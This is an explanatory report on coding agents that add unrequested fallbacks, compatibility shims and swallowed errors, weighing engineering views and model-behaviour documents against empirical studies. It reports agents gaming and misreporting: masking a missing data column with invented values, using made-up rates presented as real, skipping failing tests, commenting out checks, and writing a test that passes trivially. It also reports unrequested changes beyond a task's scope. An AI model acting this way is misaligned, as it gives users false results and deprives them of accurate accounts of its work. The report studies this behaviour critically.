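A search of the repository can still miss things that depend on the old code. A program may build a name while it is running, for example by joining `"get_"` and `"user"`. The most important settings files may be on the company's servers instead of in the repository. A database may hold old orders in the old format, although a program can often convert them all once. While a company installs an update, the old and new versions may run side by side for a few minutes. A shim can be the right choice in any of these cases, even in a private codebase, but the agent should be able to name the file, data or other program that needs it.

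*Agentic Refactoring* (2025) recommends that agents report which interfaces and callers a change affects and which checks they ran. If an agent reports "six callers, all updated" but leaves a wrapper under the old name, a reviewer can see that the wrapper has no known callers.

### Documented cases

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) catalogues 547 failures that users of AI coding tools reported on GitHub. In one, an agent working on a deployment script, which installs a program where people will use it, created deprecated "legacy wrappers" instead of simply updating the existing function. The case comes from a 2025 complaint in Claude Code's public issue tracker. The complaint's title is about Claude Code frequently violating instructions in CLAUDE.md files, where users write standing rules for the agent. So this user had given the agent rules, but Al Hasan and Biswas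 don't say whether any of them covered wrappers.

The catalogue lists the incident under "architectural degradation", a category with 25 of the 547 incidents. The category covers many kinds of poor or needless design, so 25 is not a count of shims. The catalogue contains only failures, so it can't give a rate. Public complaints also tend to be about severe and visible damage, so few people would report a wrapper that works.

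There appears to be no published count of how often agents add compatibility shims. The nearest measurement is of whether they remove old code. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took code that developers had deleted from 34 open-source Python projects and put it back into newer versions, next to its replacement. They kept 200 cases in which this made previously passing tests fail. Agents then had to remove the old code, 257 lines across 16 files on average, without breaking anything else.

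The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully solved 23% of the tasks. It deleted about 76% of the old lines on average, so it usually found much of the old code but left some in place or removed something the program needed. In one run, a DeepSeek model kept an old method it should have deleted and added another method to support it. Kimi K3 made the opposite mistake and deleted a method the current version still used. It then wrote a test that passed because the test checked only that the method was gone.

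The result closest to the renamed setting comes from a smaller experiment with three models and 40 of the tasks. When the instructions asked for cleanup, the models deleted between 50% and 70% of the old lines on average. Without an explicit request, the averages fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. An ordinary shim may be even more likely to be left in place, because it doesn't break tests as the old code in these tasks did. But Yuan, Zhou and colleagues inserted the old code themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would create it.

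Explicit instructions made a large difference in *CodeTaste* (2026) too. It tested agents on 100 refactoring tasks (restructuring code without changing what it does). Their changes matched the intended ones up to 70% of the time when the request described the refactoring in detail, but less than 8% of the time when the agents had to work out what to change. Asking again may not help, since *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that agents given repeated requests to refactor added more code than they removed and sometimes undid their own earlier edits.

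Agents sometimes break compatibility rather than preserve it. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) reports that they make unnecessary changes that break existing code, such as adding a parameter to a Java method that has to match another method elsewhere. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026), which compares breaking changes in pull requests by agents and people, notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how agents affect backward compatibility. An instruction never to keep old names could lead agents to break existing code more often.

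In one documented case, a shim written by a person turned out to be useful. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a project, parse_crontab, that had to move from Python 2 to Python 3, which no longer has `xrange`. The project's developer defined the old name once for the whole module, so code using it would still run. Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, rewrote only the lines the task tested. When the researchers added later changes from the project's history to the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed with a `NameError`.

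The comparison favours the developer, because people wrote the later code with the old name available. Without it, they would probably have used Python 3's `range`. So even inside a single repository, a shim can gain new callers after the rename, and each one makes the shim harder to remove.

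## When is a fallback the right choice, and who should decide?

Stopping at every error makes a program unreliable when it depends on many others. Suppose an online shop's product page uses 20 services, for things like prices, pictures, reviews and recommendations, and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently and any failure stops the page, the page works 0.999²⁰ of the time, or about 98%, and is down for roughly 14 hours a month. If only four of the services can stop the page, that falls to about three hours.

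### The case for carrying on

A customer who wants to buy a kettle can do without most of those services. When a system loses a feature but keeps its main function, engineers call it graceful degradation:

```python
def product_page(product):
    page = [picture(product), price(product), buy_button(product)]
    try:
        page.append(recommendations(product))
    except RecommendationsDown:
        metrics.count("recommendations_missing")
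    return page
```

The second line builds the parts that every customer needs. The line under `try` adds a panel of similar products. If the service behind the panel is down, the handler adds one to a counter that the shop's engineers watch, and the customer gets a page that lacks the panel but contains no invented information.

AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends this kind of design. A hard dependency is a service that a program can't work without, and a soft dependency is one that it can. Even a database can become a softer dependency if the shop reads prices from a copy and queues new orders while the main database is down. The shop should then tell customers only that it has received their orders, because it can't yet confirm that the kettle is in stock.

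A slow service can do as much damage as a broken one, because the page waits for it. Barking Iguana, a personal website with lessons for software engineers, recommends a timeout to limit the wait and also describes a circuit breaker. After a set number of failures, the program stops calling the service and fails each request immediately, except for an occasional call to check whether the service has recovered. The site's example is also a recommendations panel, and it says the correct fallback is to leave the panel out.

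Engineers at DoorDash, a food delivery company, recommend a second path for requests between their services, because retrying or sending the request to a healthy copy of the service doesn't help when the connection itself is down. Their main example is the system that translates the company's products, since users expect to read them in their own language.

Retries suit failures that pass quickly, such as a lost network packet. Brooker (2022) argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that retries mostly make things worse in real distributed systems, because overload often triggers them. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,200. If callers retry each failed request a second later, the 200 retries arrive with 1,200 new requests, so 400 fail, and a second after that 600 fail. Limiting the number of attempts and waiting longer before each one slows this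 growth.

Repeating an operation can also do harm by itself. If the connection drops after a bank has charged a customer's card but before the shop receives confirmation, a retry may charge the card again.

Defensive code is easiest to justify where data enters a program:

```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    quantity = int(text)
    if quantity < 1:
        raise ValueError("Please order at least one.")
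    return quantity
```

If a customer types "two", `int` raises a `ValueError`, while -3 converts successfully but makes the next two lines raise the same type of error. The code that displays the order form can catch the error and ask again. Programmers call this validation at a system boundary. A boundary is any place where data enters the program from outside, such as a form, a file or another company's service. After this check, the rest of the program can rely on the quantity being a positive whole number, so later functions don't need to handle invalid quantities.

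### Why Amazon avoids fallbacks

Jacob Gabrielson, the engineer who wrote the AWS article on avoiding fallback, says that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, even though it loses sales whenever its website is down.

Part of the argument is that a fallback more reliable than the normal method is usually worse in some other way, such as being slower or less accurate, because otherwise it would be the normal method. The program then switches to the worse method when something is already going wrong.

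Gabrielson's main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show a shipping speed next to every product. The speeds were in a supply chain database, which couldn't keep up with the website because some pages listed 25 products or more. The engineers therefore gave each web server a cache, a store of recent answers that the server can read without asking the database again. They also planned for the cache to fail. In Python, their code would look roughly like this:

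```python
if cache_healthy:
    speed = speed_from_cache(product)
else:
    speed = speed_from_database(product)
```

The last line gets the shipping speed directly from the database when the cache isn't working. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and every web server began querying the database. If a cache normally answers 95% of requests, losing every cache multiplies the load on the database by 20. Amazon's database locked up. The web servers were all waiting for it, so no page on the site would load. Amazon's warehouses around the world also stopped because they depended on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

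A test that switched off one cache would have passed, because the database could easily serve one web server. The bug appeared only when many caches failed together, which is hard to arrange in a test. Gabrielson also notes that a fallback can itself fail, and that it may run so rarely that its developers have forgotten how it works by the time someone has to fix it. Even logging errors can overload a system, because if an error suddenly becomes frequent, the stack traces can slow down the disk or fill it.

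In *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), an earlier essay for colleagues at Amazon, Gabrielson treated the number of modes as one of the most important measures of a distributed system's complexity. A fallback adds a mode that the system enters only when other things are breaking.

Amazon's alternatives mostly try to avoid having a separate fallback mode. Engineers can put the effort into making the normal method more reliable, let the caller handle the error, or deliver data before a program needs it. AWS does the last of these with the temporary credentials that programs on its servers use to identify themselves. The credentials stay valid for many hours, so a short break in delivery does no harm. If a system needs two methods, Gabrielson recommends running both all the time and choosing between their answers at random, so that a fault in either one shows up during normal operation.

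Gabrielson's article doesn't rule out leaving out the shop's recommendations panel, and AWS's guidance on graceful degradation even lists the article as further reading. Leaving out a panel creates no extra work for any other system, whereas Amazon's fallback sent the database more requests than it could handle. The article also draws on the experience of one very large company, and DoorDash's engineers reached a different view of their own systems. Gabrielson considers fallbacks much less dangerous in a program on a single computer, but still says that the usual solution when memory runs out is to let the program crash.

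### Letting it crash

Telephone exchanges have to keep calls connected even though their software contains undiscovered mistakes. Ericsson developed the programming language Erlang for this kind of system. *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (Armstrong, 2003), a doctoral thesis by one of Erlang's creators, sets out the ideas behind the language. Running copies on several machines can protect a system against broken hardware, but Armstrong observed that this doesn't help with faulty software, since every copy has the same fault.

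An Erlang program consists of many small processes that run separately and affect each other only by sending messages (Verraes, 2014, *Let It Crash*, quoting Armstrong's later book). If one process crashes, the others' data stays intact. *Let It Crash Except When You Shouldn't* (Vinoski) quotes three of the rules in Armstrong's thesis: "Let it crash", "Do not program defensively" and "Let some other process do the error recovery."

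That other process is called a supervisor. Python has no exact equivalent, but this loop shows the idea:

```python
crashes = 0
while crashes < 5:
    try:
        run_checkout()
    except Exception:
        log.exception("checkout crashed")
        crashes = crashes + 1
raise RuntimeError("checkout keeps crashing")
```

`run_checkout` serves customers until something goes wrong. The handler then logs the error and its stack trace and adds one to the crash count, and the loop restarts the checkout from the beginning. After five crashes the loop ends, and the last line reports the problem to whatever started the supervisor. A real Erlang supervisor counts only crashes within a recent period, so five crashes spread over a year wouldn't stop it.

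This broad catch is appropriate here because the supervisor doesn't try to finish the failed task or make up a result for it, so it doesn't need to understand the error. It discards the checkout's state and restarts from a known one. That works well when a rare combination of events caused the crash. If the cause is permanent, like the expired subscription in the invoice example, every restart fails too, and somebody finds out after the fifth.

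When a program restarts, a customer who was in the middle of paying may have to begin again. Most small scripts have no supervisor to restart them, so the person who runs the script has to read the stack trace, fix the problem and run it again. This works only if the script stops when it fails.

Vinoski objects to defensive code because it makes a program longer, which brings more bugs, and makes its main purpose harder to see. He adds that error-handling code is often incomplete and poorly tested, which agrees with what Yuan and colleagues found in their study of serious failures.

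Armstrong left room for fallbacks. In slides for a talk, Armstrong (2017) advised programmers to "try to do something simpler" when they can't do what they want. The first item on the same list is to detect all errors. According to Akbary's notes on an Armstrong talk, the code handling an error should also put the system into a safe state, and programmers should identify the part of the system that must be correct.

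Amazon's engineers and Erlang's put recovery in different places, but both designs report a failure to the caller or to another process instead of returning a made-up answer as if the operation had worked.

### Four conditions for a good fallback

These positions can be combined into four conditions. A fallback is a sound choice if the programmer expected the error, the substitute is acceptable to whoever uses the result, someone who could act on the failure can see that the program used the substitute, and a test has run the fallback.

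Each condition prevents a different problem. A handler that catches only expected errors won't catch a misspelled function name. Asking whether the substitute is acceptable rules out values that merely keep the program running. A visible fallback can't replace the normal method for months without anyone knowing. Testing matters because a fallback, unlike the code around it, may not run until there is an outage.

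Take the shop's product pictures, which come from an image server. When the server is down, the page can show a saved copy:

```python
def picture(product):
    try:
        return image_server.get(product)
    except ImageServerDown:
        metrics.count("saved_picture_used")
        return saved_pictures[product]
```

The handler catches only one kind of failure, so any other error still gets through. Yesterday's picture shows customers what the kettle looks like as well as today's does, so they don't need a notice. Engineers can see from the counter how often the shop is using old pictures. If there is no saved copy, the last line raises an exception instead of displaying some other product.

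The test takes four lines:

```python
def test_saved_picture():
    saved_pictures["kettle"] = "kettle.jpg"
    image_server.stop()
    assert picture("kettle") == "kettle.jpg"
```

The test stores a picture, switches off a test version of the image server and checks that the function returns the stored picture. Making an operation fail on purpose is called fault injection. The test wouldn't catch a problem like Amazon's, but this fallback is unlikely to have that problem if each web server keeps its own copies, because then no other system gets extra requests.

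The exchange rate is a harder case. No reader of the report would accept a default of 1.0, even if the agent had foreseen an outage of the rate service and had logged and tested the default. Yesterday's rate would be a better fallback. If it was 0.91 and the true rate is 0.90, the $200,000 in dollar invoices comes out €2,000 too high instead of €20,000, an error of about 0.4% of the night's total. A sales manager looking for trends could accept that if the report is labeled with the date of the rate. An accountant preparing a tax return might need the official rate for the exact date and be unable to use any substitute.

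Granting access when a permission check can't be completed, known as failing open, is unacceptable however well the programmer has logged and tested it. Reusing the last known answer is also risky, because an employee who lost access this morning would still have it this afternoon. AWS accepts some staleness of this kind when it issues credentials that last for hours, but it chose that period knowing what the credentials protect. A hospital might even decide to let emergency department doctors open records while the permission system is down and log each use for later review, but a programmer shouldn't make that decision alone.

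| | Saved product picture | Rate of 1.0 for dollars | Access when the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error? | Yes, the handler names it | Partly, since `except Exception` also catches programming mistakes | Partly, for the same reason |
| Acceptable substitute? | Yes | No | No, except by a deliberate decision |
| Visible? | Yes, to the engineers | No | No |
| Tested? | Yes | No | No |
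| Better response | None needed | Stop the report, or use a recent rate and label it | Refuse access and report the failure |

### Who chooses the substitute?

A programmer can apply most of the test by reading the code to see which errors a handler catches, whether it records them and whether an automated test covers it. But whether the substitute is acceptable depends on what the result is for, and the code seldom shows that. The function `rate_to_euros` would look the same in code for a sales chart as in code for a tax return.

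An employee who has worked at the company for a year may know that the accounts department uses the nightly report, but a coding agent that started five minutes ago has only the repository and the user's request. If the request doesn't mention errors, the agent has at least three options: do only what the user asked, do what a competent engineer would do without being told, or ask what the user wants (or at least disclose what it chose).

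OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents about how their models should behave, and these bear on the choice of whether to use a fallback. OpenAI last revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. Both documents describe intended behavior, and the models may not fully match it. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in an earlier edition that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and the preface to Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* has a similar warning about Claude.

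An agent that does only what the user asked is more predictable. The 2025 Model Spec supports this approach by holding a model to an agreed scope of autonomy, OpenAI's term for the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must stop for approval. The model must stay within that scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would give a much better result, the model should tell the user and ask. OpenAI also prohibited models from pursuing goals that are not "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". By this standard, `return 30` in the settings example is outside the request.

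But people leave a lot out of their requests because they take it for granted. Someone who asks for an order form doesn't add that it shouldn't crash when a customer types "two" instead of "2". The current Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says that a model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed". OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should exercise good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address.

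Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. It also suggests that Claude consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position. Its examples of professional standards include doing careful work even if nobody will check it, but also staying within the scope of the task.

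An agent should meet the standards of a competent engineer, but competent engineers disagree about fallbacks. One from DoorDash might add a second path where one from Amazon would let the caller handle the error, and an Erlang programmer might write no handler at all. The standard works where nearly all of them would agree, such as on checking an order form or keeping documents private when a permission check fails. It doesn't settle whether yesterday's exchange rate is good enough for a report, because a competent engineer would need to ask what the report is for.

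An agent that guesses anyway risks becoming a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which OpenAI's current Model Spec says undermines human agency. A silent default fits this description because the agent has decided that the user would prefer a wrong total to a missing one, and the user doesn't know there was a decision to make.

### Asking, or saying what was done

Asking the user about every possible failure is slow, because almost every line that opens a file or contacts another computer can fail. If a task involves 40 such lines and the user needs 30 seconds per answer, they spend 20 minutes on questions, most of them trivial. If the user has stepped away, the agent stops at the first question and waits for them to return. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that confirming every step would often be impractical, and that too many requests for approval could teach users to approve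 everything automatically.

Disclosing the behavior in one line takes much less time. At the end of the invoice task, the agent could write, "If the rate service is unavailable, the report stops with an error." If it did add a fallback, it could write, "If the rate service is unavailable, the report uses the previous day's rate, with a note at the top saying so." Either sentence takes a few seconds to read, and a user who disagrees can reply at once.

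Both companies' documents support this middle course. When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI's 2025 edition tells models to make a safe guess if they can, state their assumptions and ask questions when appropriate. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, so they suggest that Claude look for ways to ask someone a question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse.

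OpenAI's rules on side effects support the same conclusion, though OpenAI wrote them mainly for actions such as sending emails and deleting files. OpenAI asks models to minimize the chance of bad surprises, which it defined as unexpected and lasting bad outcomes that the user may not have intended to allow. A month of wrong invoice totals seems to fit that definition. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 revision moved these rules from a level that nobody can override to one that users can, so a user could tell the agent not to follow them.

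Disclosure has limits, because a summary with 30 such lines is no better than 30 questions. The agent should save these lines for choices that could change a result somebody relies on. The person who reads the summary may not be the person who reads the report, so the program should also mark in the report when it used an old rate. Some choices justify a question even if it delays the work. If the program pays suppliers instead of adding up sales, a wrong rate can lead to overpayments that the company may not get back.

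When the agent can't ask and doesn't know the purpose, letting the error through is usually the better guess. If that guess is wrong, the program stops, the user sees why, and adding a fallback takes a few minutes, whereas the user has to discover a hidden fallback before they can remove it. The exception is a program that would do serious damage by stopping, such as one that controls a pump. In that case, the agent has a good reason to ask before it writes anything.

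### Misjudgment and false reports

An agent can follow all of this and still choose badly. Suppose it uses yesterday's exchange rate and tells the user, and the accounts department later says the report needed the official rate. This is an honest misjudgment that human engineers make too, and the user had the information to correct it.

It is different if the agent can't reach the rate service, hard-codes made-up rates so that the program will run, and tells the user that the report is finished. The code may be almost identical to an ordinary silent default, but the agent's account of its work is false. Agents did this in the experiments described earlier, when they replaced missing data with random numbers and presented the results as real.

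Made-up data can be useful if the agent discloses it. Programmers often use placeholder values while they wait for the real ones. If an agent writes "these rates are placeholders, because I couldn't connect to the service", the user can test the rest of the program and knows what is missing.

Both companies' documents are clear on this point. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to say explicitly when they can't carry out an instruction, then attempt the remaining ones. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The current edition makes honesty one of its five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

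Askell and colleagues write that Claude should not deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise, and that it can report that it sees no way to do a task as specified. Their standard of honesty is stricter than the one most people apply to each other, and rules out even white lies, such as telling someone you love a gift you dislike (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

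Many unrequested fallbacks fall between these two cases. The agent writes `except Exception: return 1.0`, perhaps because it has seen similar code many times, and describes the change only as "added currency conversion" in its summary. The summary is true, and the agent may not have intended to mislead, but the user can't tell from it that the conversion might not happen. Whatever its reason for writing the handler, the agent could have explained this in one more sentence.

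## How often do coding agents swallow errors or add fallbacks?

The most direct evidence comes from a comparison of 1,910 source files from public projects. Files from coding agents failed a check for suppressed exceptions about 1.4 times as often as files from human programmers, but the two groups did equally badly on a check for fallbacks. The agents date from August 2025 or earlier, and the comparison did not account for what users had asked for. Other studies measured related things, such as unrequested changes of any kind or complaints from users, but none gives a rate for unrequested fallbacks alone.

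### How the AIRA scanner counts

Parris used AIRA, the auditing framework mentioned earlier, to make the comparison. Its scanner reads code without running it. For a Python file, it works out the structure, such as which lines belong to which `except`, and checks it against fixed rules. The same file always gets the same result, which isn't guaranteed if an AI model judges the code.

AIRA has 15 checks, 13 of which are automatic. Each match with a rule counts as a finding, so a file with five bad handlers can produce five findings. The scanner rates a finding as high severity if the code clearly hides a failure, medium if it creates a risky ambiguity, and low if it is a scattered fallback that may be acceptable in context.

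The checks don't correspond exactly to the four forms described earlier. This table gives the closest check for each form and the number of failures in the larger of Parris's two comparisons, which had 955 files in each group:

| Form | Closest AIRA check | Agents' files | Human files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowed error | Broad suppression of exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| Silent default | Return values where `None` could mean "missing" or "failed" | 30 | 32 |
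| Fallback code path | Fallbacks scattered through the code | 33 | 35 |
| Compatibility shim | Parallel versions of the same logic (needs a human reviewer) | Not counted | Not counted |

Only the check for exceptions shows a clear difference. It probably also catches some silent defaults. `rate_to_euros` from the invoice example would likely fail this check because of the `except Exception`, although the wrong totals come from the 1.0 inside the handler. A default such as `prices.get(item, 0)` would probably pass every check, since it has no handler and doesn't return `None`.

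### The two file comparisons

The agents' files came from a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The data end on 1 August 2025, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026).

Parris began with a pilot of 300 files from agents and 300 from people, split equally among JavaScript, Python and TypeScript. The human files came from projects last changed before 2022, so today's coding agents can't have written them. The agents' files had 80 high-severity findings and the human files had 61, a ratio of about 1.3. But the human files had more medium-severity findings and more findings in total (279 against 252).

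The human-written files in the pilot came from only 21 projects, compared with 126 for the agent-written files, so a few unusual files could distort the result. One file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in the human-written TypeScript.

For the stricter study, Parris collected new human files from GitHub pull requests and excluded any with signs of AI authorship. A program then matched them to the agents' files by language and size, using at most four files from any project. These are the high-severity findings per file in both studies:

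| Language | Pilot, agents | Pilot, people | Stricter study, agents | Stricter study, people | Ratio in stricter study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| All | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |

Parris says the better human sample removed the doubt about TypeScript. That sample can't explain the change in Python, where the human rate hardly changed and the agents' rate nearly tripled. Both samples of agents' files came from AIDev, so the result seems to depend heavily on which files a researcher draws.

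The result for suppressed exceptions is steadier. In the pilot, the agents' files had 61 failures on that check and the human files had 43, a ratio of 1.42, and the ratio was the same in the stricter study. If each failure is one file, as the totals suggest, 28% of the agents' files in the stricter study suppressed exceptions, but so did 19% of the human ones.

### What the 1.80 measures

The ratio of 1.80 doesn't measure how common fallbacks are, and it may not include any. In a separate audit of six company systems, Parris found that the fallback check produced only low-severity findings, which the ratio excludes. If the scanner behaved the same way in the public files, fallbacks contributed nothing to the 1.80. The stricter study had 65 low-severity findings in the agents' files and 66 in the human files, which is consistent with the result that fallbacks were about equally common in both.

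The 1.80 also includes problems other than swallowed errors. Other checks that produced only high-severity findings in the audit look for settings that turn off safeguards, or for code that retries a write without guarding against writing twice. The 1.42 is the better estimate for swallowed errors.

The counts of 33 fallbacks for agents and 35 for people aren't enough to conclude that agents add no more fallbacks than people do. The check is a heuristic for fallbacks scattered through a program, so it may miss a single tidy one, such as the wiki program's switch to alphabetical groups. It also doesn't measure whether anyone wanted the fallbacks it counts. The counts would be the same if a team had agreed on 30 of the 35 human fallbacks and nobody had asked for 30 of the agents' 33.

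AIRA also counts failures per file, not per handler. Suppose agents write 20 handlers in a set of files, people write 10 in a similar set, and one in five is bad in both. The agents' files then contain four bad handlers and the human files two, even though the failure rate per handler is the same. Parris's figures therefore can't show whether agents write worse handlers or just more of them, and those problems would need different remedies.

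*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much error handling agents write. It sorted about 22,000 lines of Python added by agents into nine categories, and 1,356 of them (about 6%) fell into the try/except category. Tests didn't cover 81% of those lines. In Java the share was about 2%, even though Java forces programmers to deal with some exceptions. The Java sample was small, however, with fewer than 2,000 lines. These figures have no human comparison, and they don't separate good handlers from bad ones.

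Parris, the only author of the AIRA paper, also built the scanner and based its rules on a hypothesis that training favors code that appears to work. The scanner applies the same rules to both groups, and the human files did worse on one check, for unsupervised background tasks, so the comparison isn't circular. But the hypothesis influenced which patterns the scanner looks for, and the severity ratings are Parris's own heuristics. An independent team with its own rules might get a different ratio.

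Files matched by language and size can still differ in other ways. A file that contacts six online services has more reason to contain error handlers than one that sorts a list, and agents may receive more tasks of one kind than the other. The scanner can't identify who wrote each line, so it could attribute a person's old handler to an agent that later edited the file. If some people used AI without saying so, the human group contains AI-written code, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

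Parris acknowledges that some of the flagged code is intentional. The supervisor loop described earlier, for example, might fail the exception check. Somebody would have to read the code and the request that led to it to find out how many of the 263 failures involved a handler the user hadn't wanted.

The audit of the six company systems produced 4,120 findings in 1,643 files, including 1,239 for suppressed exceptions. That is 2.5 findings per file, twice the rate in the agents' public files. But Parris had first noticed the pattern in these systems, so their rate doesn't show how common such code usually is. There was also no human-written code to compare them with.

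### Twiss's missing column

A scanner finds patterns in finished code. An experiment can instead give a model a problem that it can't solve and see what it writes. Jamie Twiss, chief executive of Carrington Labs, a company that builds risk models for lenders, described a small test of this kind in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. It used code like this:

```python
df = pd.read_csv("data.csv")
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1
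```

The first line reads a table from a file. The second is meant to add 1 to each number in the `index_value` column and store the results in a new column. The table has no `index_value` column, so Python stops with an error that includes the missing name.

Twiss sent an error caused by a missing data column to nine versions of OpenAI's GPT models, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. No change to the code can supply the missing data, so a good answer would point out that the column is missing or help the user find out why. Twiss classed each answer as helpful, useless or counterproductive, and counted inventing data to avoid the error as counterproductive.

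GPT-4 usually either explained that the column was probably missing or wrote code that would report it as missing. In nine of its ten trials, GPT-4.1 wrote code that printed the names of the columns that did exist, with a comment suggesting that the user check them. GPT-5 made the error disappear every time, with code equivalent to this:

```python
df["new_column"] = df.index + 1
```

`df.index` is the table's row numbering, which normally starts at 0, so adding 1 fills the new column with 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the missing column was meant to hold a stock market index with values around 5,000, every number in the new column would be wrong, but the program would run without an error. GPT-5's line contains no `try` or `except`, so AIRA's exception check would have nothing to flag.

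In an online discussion of the article, a commenter called lad criticized the prompt, arguing that asking for a fix with no explanation invites a bad one. The commenter could also imagine a programmer typing `index_value` by mistake. If the user meant the row index, GPT-5's answer is what they wanted. The commenter still agreed with Twiss that the output was getting worse.

An experiment on a different kind of task supports the complaint about the prompt. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents received data from online services along with a warning that the data looked suspect. They gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time, which fell to 18.2% when a short extra instruction allowed them to answer "cannot be determined". Twiss's demand for only code may have discouraged the models from saying that they couldn't do the task.

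But every model received the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why they behaved differently. The required format also allowed helpful answers like GPT-4.1's, because code can print column names and contain a comment. GPT-5 may have behaved differently because it followed the ban on commentary more literally. If so, the test partly measures how strictly a model follows formatting instructions.

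A larger weakness is that the experiment had only one task. Ten repetitions show how consistently a model responds to that task, but not how often it would hide errors in ordinary work. Even for this task, ten out of ten doesn't prove that a model always hides the error, because a model that hid it 75% of the time would still do so in all ten trials in about one of every 18 runs of the experiment.

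Twiss repeated the test on Anthropic's Claude models and reported a similar trend, with newer models more likely to cover up the problem. All of these models are now old, so the result mainly shows how GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differed. It doesn't establish that the trend continued.

### Nine failure patterns from building applications

Columbia DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, published a broader but less precise study in January 2026. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five tools: Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. They worked by "vibe coding", which means describing what an application should do and letting the AI model write the code. They recorded every failure they saw, from small display bugs to crashes, and sorted several hundred of them into nine patterns:

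- a display that doesn't match the request
- lost or inconsistent state, such as a to-do list that returns to the wrong order
- wrong business rules
- database errors
- failed connections to outside services
- security holes
- repeated code
- edits that overlook other parts of the codebase
- poor error handling

Error handling was one of the lab's three main findings. It reported that agents "prioritize runnable code over correctness" and repeatedly suppress errors instead of telling users. In its example, a user of a journal app clicks a button to summarize an entry, and the request fails. The code catches the error and writes it to the browser's developer console, which most users never open. The user sees "Generating…" indefinitely.

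DAPLab gives no count for any of the patterns, so its study can't show what share of the failures involved suppressed errors. Even a count for the error-handling pattern would have been too low, because the lab classified a silent default in the same journal app as a failed connection to an outside service. The agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, so the request to the AI service failed and the app displayed a fixed text beginning "Today was a good day".

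The researchers used the applications as well as looking at the code, so they could see failures that a scanner might miss. They also worked with each application over many rounds of changes, as users do. But they had no human-built applications for comparison, and they tested the versions of the tools available in November 2025. Two of the five tools, Claude and Cline, ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

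### Unrequested changes at Meta

Some general studies of agents' mistakes count unrequested changes, of which fallbacks are only one kind. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to label 42,807 sessions with coding agents at Meta and found unrequested changes in 2,833 of them (6.6%). The label covered any modification outside the user's request, such as an edit to an unrelated file.

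The share was 6.55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Both models are from 2025, but the difference suggests that the rate can vary between models from the same company.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 6.6%. Nanda and colleagues required the classifier to be right about at least 80% of the sessions it flagged. If it was right about exactly 80%, real cases would make up 5.3% of sessions, plus any the classifier missed. Developers at Meta also used the agents to explain or review code. Sessions without edits can't contain unrequested edits, so the rate may be higher among sessions that changed code.

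Fallbacks are probably among the cases the classifier was most likely to miss. Nanda and colleagues developed their categories from sessions that users had disliked, and they gave the classifier examples from users' complaints. A user who asked for one function will notice changes in four other files and may complain. The user is much less likely to notice a three-line fallback inside the requested function, especially when the program appears to work.

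### What users complain about

Public complaints have the same weakness to a greater degree. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used an AI model to find descriptions of agents departing from what their users expected. The posts contained 6,623 such failures, in 23 categories. The two relevant categories were acting outside the scope of the task (7.5% of failures) and "deceptive optimization" (1.9%), in which an agent appears to succeed without doing what the user needed. In one example, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped.

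None of the 23 categories is specific to swallowed errors or fallbacks. Al Hasan and Biswas, whose catalogue of GitHub complaints included the unwanted legacy wrappers, have a closer category called "evasive repair", for agents that hide a warning, error or failing test instead of fixing its cause. They found 13 cases among 547 incidents, or 2.4%. In one, an agent that had to fix an error caused by mismatched data types commented out the code that checked the data and left notes to finish the work later.

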